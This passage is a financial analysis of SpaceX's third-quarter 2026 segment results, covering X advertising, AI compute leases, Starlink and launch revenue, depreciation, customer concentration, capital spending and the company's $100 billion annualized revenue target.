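SpaceX blamed the decline on a change of advertising platform, the software through which companies buy ads, choose an audience and measure results. It said the change had "impacted ad sales for a short period of time". But on the August earnings call, Johnsen credited the same overhaul for the small rise between the first and second quarters. Techdirt found it suspicious that one change could explain both the fall and the recovery.

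The two explanations are compatible, because moving to a new system can disrupt sales at first and improve them later. The timing supports SpaceX's account. The decline from a year earlier was smaller in the second quarter than in the first, and in the third quarter revenue rose by $171 million, or 47%, to $538 million. That was about 10% above the average for the last two quarters of 2025. Growth from the third quarter of 2025 was probably a little higher, since advertisers usually spend most before Christmas.

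That doesn't prove that the new platform caused the jump. The final weeks of the soccer World Cup fell in July, and sports events tend to attract advertisers to X. One strong quarter also can't show whether the improvement will last.

X's advertisers have also changed. After Musk's takeover, X depended more on crypto, gambling and political advertisers, according to Digiday's *X’s advertiser base is beginning to resemble its pre-Musk era* (2026). The research firm Sensor Tower's list of the ten largest US advertisers on X in 2026 is more conventional. Comcast is first, with spending up 372% from a year earlier, and the list also includes Amazon, the NFL, AT&T and American Express.

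The list also includes xAI, whose spending rose by 4,587%, and SpaceX, whose spending rose by 492%. SpaceX can't count those purchases as revenue because it would be paying itself. Outside estimates of spending on X may therefore overstate the recovery, but the $538 million in the filing should include only money from other companies.

Google is also on the list, so some of what it pays SpaceX is for advertising. Sensor Tower did not publish the amounts, but they must be small compared with the rent on 110,000 chips.

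According to Techdirt, Musk told investors at the time of the takeover that X's advertising revenue would reach $12 billion a year. That would be $3 billion a quarter, more than five times what X earned in the third quarter of 2026.

### How the mix turned over

| Period | Advertising | Solutions and infrastructure | Advertising's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $2,323 million | $638 million | 78% |
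| 2024 | $1,728 million | $892 million | 66% |
| 2025 | $1,844 million | $1,357 million | 58% |
| January–March 2026 | $343 million | $475 million | 42% |
| April–June 2026 | $367 million | $2,194 million | 14% |
| July–September 2026 | $538 million | $7,022 million | 7% |

The amounts in the table come from filings, and the shares are calculated from them. Advertising's share fell in every period. In 2024 it fell because advertising revenue shrank by about a quarter. In 2025 advertising revenue grew, but more slowly than subscription revenue. Advertising fell below half of the segment's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, before Anthropic signed its lease, because subscriptions kept growing while X was changing its advertising platform.

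The leases account for nearly all of the drop in advertising's share of segment revenue, from 42% in the first quarter to 7% in the third. Advertising revenue rose by 57% over the same period, and the third-quarter figure was 17% above the quarterly average for 2025. If solutions and infrastructure revenue had stayed at its first-quarter level of $475 million, advertising would have made up 53% of the segment in the third quarter.

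Advertising would not regain its old share of the segment's revenue even if every compute tenant left. The estimates above for Cursor, Grok and subscriptions imply that third-quarter revenue without any leases would have been $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, with advertising supplying 30% to 35% of it. That share would be lower in a quarter that included all of Cursor's sales.

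## How the segment compares with Starlink and rocket launches

The Super Intelligence segment had more revenue in the third quarter than SpaceX's other two segments combined. But the Connectivity segment, mostly Starlink, earned over five times as much operating income.

| July–September 2026 | Super Intelligence | Connectivity | Space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $7,560 million | $5,248 million | $1,767 million |
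| Share of company revenue | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| Growth from a year earlier | 830% | 69% | 6% |
| Growth from the second quarter | 195% | 22% | 84% |
| Operating income | $431 million | $2,367 million | −$7 million |
| Operating margin | 6% | 45% | about 0% |
| Capital expenditure | $16,444 million | $3,149 million, including Space | Included with Connectivity |

The revenue and operating income come from SpaceX's results, and Gerut gave the yearly growth of Connectivity and Space. The other percentages are calculations. The $3,149 million is also a calculation. It is the company's $19,593 million of capital expenditure minus the Super Intelligence figure in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $4.4 Billion Profit After a Year-Earlier Loss* (2026).

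### Why Connectivity earned more from less revenue

Most of the difference in profit comes from depreciation, which spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over the years a company expects to use it. If SpaceX buys $5 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it records a $250 million expense every quarter, whether or not anyone rents them.

Connectivity and Super Intelligence look almost equally profitable by SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation, interest, tax, staff pay in shares and some one-off charges. Connectivity's adjusted EBITDA was $3.50 billion in the third quarter, or 67% of its revenue, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports $8.8 billion for the whole company. If the charges left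 out for Space stayed at their second-quarter level, Space contributed about $0.3 billion of that total and Super Intelligence about $5.0 billion, or 66% of its revenue.

The excluded charges therefore came to about $4.5 billion at Super Intelligence, or 60% of its revenue, compared with $1.1 billion, or 22%, at Connectivity. Depreciation, together with amortization (the same kind of charge for assets such as acquired software), made up 78% of these charges at Super Intelligence in the second quarter. If that share held in the third quarter, the two came to about $3.5 billion. The figure may be lower, because the excluded charges now also include share awards for Cursor's staff.

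Satellites wear out too, but they cost SpaceX much less relative to the revenue they bring in. The second-quarter release from SpaceX breaks down each segment's costs:

| April–June 2026 | Super Intelligence | Share of its revenue | Connectivity | Share of its revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of revenue | $1,106 million | 43% | $2,060 million | 48% |
| Research and development | $2,178 million | 85% | $294 million | 7% |
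| Sales and administration | $532 million | 21% | $281 million | 7% |
| Depreciation and amortization within these costs | $1,885 million | 74% | $805 million | 19% |

Cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, took a slightly smaller share of revenue at Super Intelligence than at Connectivity. Research took a much larger share, and much of that research cost was depreciation. The segment's depreciation and amortization exceeded its entire cost of revenue by $779 million, so SpaceX must have charged at least that much to research or administration. It most likely counts the chips that train Grok as a research cost.

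The segment's low profit therefore partly reflects the cost of developing Grok, and doesn't mean leasing chips is a poor business. Musk said in August that only 10% of the computing capacity SpaceX builds will go to Grok, according to Fast Feed. Leasing out more chips would move their depreciation from research to cost of revenue, but SpaceX would collect rent to cover it.

That seems to have begun in the third quarter. The segment's revenue rose by $5.0 billion from the second quarter and its operating costs, which included Cursor's from mid-August, rose by $3.3 billion, so about a third of the added revenue became operating income.

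### What drives Starlink's revenue

*Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (Keith, 2026) reported that Starlink had 13.6 million consumer subscribers at the end of September. That was 1.6 million more than in June. Analysts had expected an increase of 2.29 million, but Connectivity's revenue still beat their forecast by about $330 million.

Business and government customers probably explain why. They supplied 42% of the segment's revenue in the second quarter, after their spending rose 108% in a year. SpaceX had signed a major agreement with American Airlines, and several other airlines had begun using its service. It had also won more than $6 billion in multi-year US government contracts for Starshield, its secure satellite network for governments.

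Consumer revenue depends on the number of subscribers and how much each pays per month on average. SpaceX calculates this average by dividing service revenue by the average number of subscribers and then by the number of months (New Space Economy, 2026). The average was $66 in each of the first two quarters of 2026, down from $85 in the second quarter of 2025. Growth outside North America and cheaper plans caused the fall, according to Subscription Insider's *Starlink Doubles Subscribers to 12 Million as Average Revenue Falls* (2026).

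An average of 12.8 million subscribers paying $66 a month would have brought in about $2.5 billion in the third quarter. Consumer revenue in the second quarter was about $0.3 billion higher than the same calculation gives, presumably because SpaceX also sells dishes and other equipment. Adding $0.3 billion to the third-quarter figure gives consumer revenue of about $2.8 billion, which leaves $2.4 billion from business and government customers.

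On this estimate, those customers supplied about two thirds of Connectivity's growth between the two quarters. The estimate assumes that the average payment didn't change. Consumers could have supplied all of the growth only if the average had risen from $66 to about $82, which seems unlikely because SpaceX is growing by selling cheaper plans.

*SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses* (Condon, 2026) quotes Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, as saying that Starlink "looks to be accelerating". The figures only partly support him. Connectivity's year-over-year revenue growth rose from 66% in the second quarter to 69% in the third, but its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 32% to 22%.

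### Why Space revenue understates launch activity

SpaceX launched 35 rockets in the third quarter, and 23 of them carried its own payloads, mostly Starlink satellites. Space revenue comes only from outside customers, as The Primer Desk noted, so it reflects the other 12 launches and some development contracts. Customers' share is even smaller by weight, with their payloads making up 18% of the mass that SpaceX put into orbit in the second quarter.

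Like Cursor's use of SpaceX's chips, an internal launch produces no revenue. Under US accounting rules, the cost of putting an asset in place is normally part of the asset's value, so SpaceX would add the launch cost to the value of the satellites and charge it to Connectivity gradually, as depreciation.

SpaceX's second-quarter figures fit that treatment. The Space segment's cost of revenue was $329 million. That would average less than $9 million for each of the quarter's 38 launches, which is implausibly low for a rocket that loses its upper stage on every flight. The average is up to $33 million if the cost covers only the 10 customer launches.

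Customers paid an average of about $65 million per launch in the second quarter. At that price, the 23 internal launches in the third quarter would have been worth about $1.5 billion. Counting them would have raised Space revenue from $1.8 billion to $3.3 billion but left the company's total revenue unchanged.

Connectivity gets its launches at cost, but this doesn't explain why it earned more than Super Intelligence. Even if Connectivity had paid an extra $1.5 billion for the quarter's launches and expensed it all immediately, its operating income would have been about $0.9 billion, twice that of Super Intelligence.

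Space revenue rose from $962 million in the second quarter to $1,767 million in the third, although SpaceX launched fewer rockets in total. Two more customer launches at the second-quarter average price would have added only $130 million of the $805 million increase. The rest must have come from more expensive launches or from development work. The Primer Desk described development work as longer contracts for government programs that use the Falcon and Starship rockets and the Dragon capsule.

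Revenue from such work is uneven, and a change in customers can matter more than the number of launches. Payload attributed the second quarter's 29% growth in Space revenue from a year earlier to a "richer mix of paying customers". A similar jump occurred in 2025, from $746 million in the second quarter to about $1.7 billion in the third. The latest jump is therefore weak evidence of a lasting rise, and yearly growth of 6% is a better guide.

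The extra revenue brought the Space segment close to breaking even, after an operating loss of $542 million in the second quarter. Payload attributed that loss mainly to $1.1 billion of research, most of it on Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is still testing. Without research spending, the segment would have made a profit of about $530 million that quarter.

### Why net profit was larger than operating income

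The three segments' operating income adds up to $2,791 million, but SpaceX's net profit was $4,404 million. Net profit is normally lower than operating income because companies pay interest and tax, so SpaceX must have gained at least $1.6 billion from something other than running its businesses.

Interest on SpaceX's cash can't account for much of the gain. At 4% a year, its $100 billion in cash and securities would earn about $1 billion a quarter. SpaceX paid $629 million of interest in the second quarter, and the bonds it issued in late June add about $366 million a quarter. Interest earned and paid would roughly cancel out, unless SpaceX used some of the new money to repay older debt.

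The most likely sources are gains on investments and a tax benefit. SpaceX's other income and expenses can swing by billions of dollars, and came to a loss of about $1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A gain of similar size in the third quarter would be enough. The company's digital assets, worth $1.1 billion in June, could have produced it only by more than doubling in value.

The Cursor purchase may also have contributed. SpaceX has made large losses that could reduce its future tax bills, and accounting rules let a company record that benefit once it has good reason to expect enough taxable income to use them. Buying a business with valuable software and customer contracts can provide that reason. The benefit would be recorded only once and would not reflect Cursor's performance.

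Operating income is therefore the better measure of what SpaceX's businesses earned. It was $2.8 billion, after a loss of $273 million a year earlier.

Reports differ on the net loss for the third quarter of 2025. Gerut put it at $5.5 billion, EconoTimes at $1.054 billion, and Keith and Wheatley at a rounded $1.1 billion. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, because Wheatley reported a loss of 36 cents per share and SpaceX had about 2.93 billion shares in the previous quarter, which gives $1.05 billion. A likely source of Gerut's error is SpaceX's second-quarter release, which lists a loss to shareholders of $5,488 million for the first half of 2026.

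### Who pays SpaceX

The segments also differ in how many customers they depend on.

| Payer | Third-quarter revenue | Share of company revenue | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer B (Anthropic, according to Bloomberg) | $5.03 billion | 34.5% | Filed share |
| Other compute tenants | $0.7–0.9 billion | 5–6% | Estimated |
| The other large customer, apparently the US government | $2.42 billion | 16.6% | Filed share |
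| Starlink consumers | about $2.8 billion | 19% | Estimated |
| Everyone else | about $3.5 billion | 24% | Remainder |

The last row includes airlines and other businesses that use Starlink, commercial launch customers, X's advertisers, and people who pay for Cursor, Grok or X.

A few AI companies supplied about 40% of SpaceX's revenue, roughly twice as much as all of Starlink's consumers. To replace Customer B's payments, SpaceX would need about 25 million more subscribers paying $66 a month, nearly double the number it has now. Starlink's customers can also cancel, but they decide separately, so SpaceX would see a decline coming over several quarters. Anthropic alone could remove up to a third of SpaceX's revenue within months.

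The government paid SpaceX $2.42 billion in the quarter, $0.65 billion more than the Space segment's total revenue, so at least that much went to other segments, almost certainly for Starshield and other satellite services. The government supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or roughly $0.9 billion a quarter. Its payments have more than doubled since then, but its share of revenue has fallen because revenue from the AI leases grew even faster.

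Government contracts last longer than the AI leases but depend on politics. Condon reported that House Democrats had called for investigations into SpaceX's federal contracts and into Musk's work with the Department of Government Efficiency.

### Capital expenditure

Super Intelligence accounted for 84% of SpaceX's capital expenditure in the third quarter. The segment spent $2.18 on data centers and other assets for every dollar of revenue. Connectivity and Space together spent 45 cents.

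The segment's spending has fallen quickly relative to its revenue. It spent more than $9 for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and about $6 in the second. Between the second and third quarters, its capital expenditure rose only 4% while its revenue nearly tripled.

Boucher (2026) reported in *SpaceX Q3 2026* that Johnsen expects spending across the whole company to jump again in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion. That is about twice the second-quarter level of $18.4 billion. In August, executives had told investors to expect spending at or above that level, according to Semafor.

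It would bring the total for 2026 to between $83 billion and $88 billion. Gerut reported that analysts had expected about $70 billion, even after raising their forecasts in August. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) found that they had raised their estimate of the AI segment's capital expenditure for the year by 39% at that time, and their estimate of its revenue by 25%.

SpaceX can't pay for this from its current earnings. Even if adjusted EBITDA rose by half from the third quarter, to about $13 billion, the company would need another $22 billion to $27 billion from its cash or lenders. At that pace, its reserves would last much less than the six quarters that its second-quarter spending implied.

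The spending will also reduce future profit through depreciation. If SpaceX spreads the cost of its data centers over five years, the $16.4 billion spent in the third quarter will add about $0.8 billion to quarterly costs once the equipment is in use. The fourth-quarter spending could add twice as much. The leases due to start or grow by December should bring in more than enough revenue to cover these charges, but the charges would continue if the tenants left.

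### The $100 billion target

Johnsen based the target of $100 billion in annualized revenue on the compute deals and Cursor, and Musk expected SpaceX to reach it without doing anything more.

The target requires about $8.3 billion of revenue in December. The table adds up what the company could earn that month from its existing businesses and signed contracts.

| Source of December revenue | Low estimate | High estimate |
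| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, at its full fee | $3.10 billion | $3.10 billion |
| Google and Reflection AI, at their full fees | $1.07 billion | $1.07 billion |
| The $6.7 billion of six-month agreements | $0 | $1.12 billion |
| Cursor | $0.25 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Grok, X subscriptions, data and advertising | $0.42 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Connectivity | $1.75 billion | $2.29 billion |
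| Space | $0.32 billion | $0.59 billion |
| Total | $6.91 billion | $9.02 billion |
| Annualized | $83 billion | $108 billion |

The low estimate assumes that Connectivity stops growing, that Space revenue falls back to its second-quarter level, and that all the six-month agreements are with Anthropic, whose full fee would already include them. The high estimate assumes that Connectivity keeps growing by 22% a quarter and that all the six-month agreements are with other customers.

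SpaceX could reach the target, but Musk overstated how secure it is. If all the six-month agreements are with Anthropic, even the high estimates for everything else come to only about $95 billion. If none are, SpaceX would reach about $99 billion with no growth in its other businesses, as long as Space revenue holds at its third-quarter level. A new lease that begins before December could also make up a shortfall.

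Both estimates depend on SpaceX delivering all of Anthropic's capacity on time. A delay of a few weeks could push some of the $3.1 billion into January. That would make little difference to SpaceX's business but could cause it to miss the target.

Reaching the target also wouldn't mean that SpaceX will earn $100 billion in 2027, because much of the rent could end in the spring. In August, Musk moved his forecast of $1 trillion in revenue forward from 2031 to 2030, Semafor reported. To meet that forecast from a rate of $100 billion at the end of 2026, SpaceX would have to grow by nearly 80% a year for four years.
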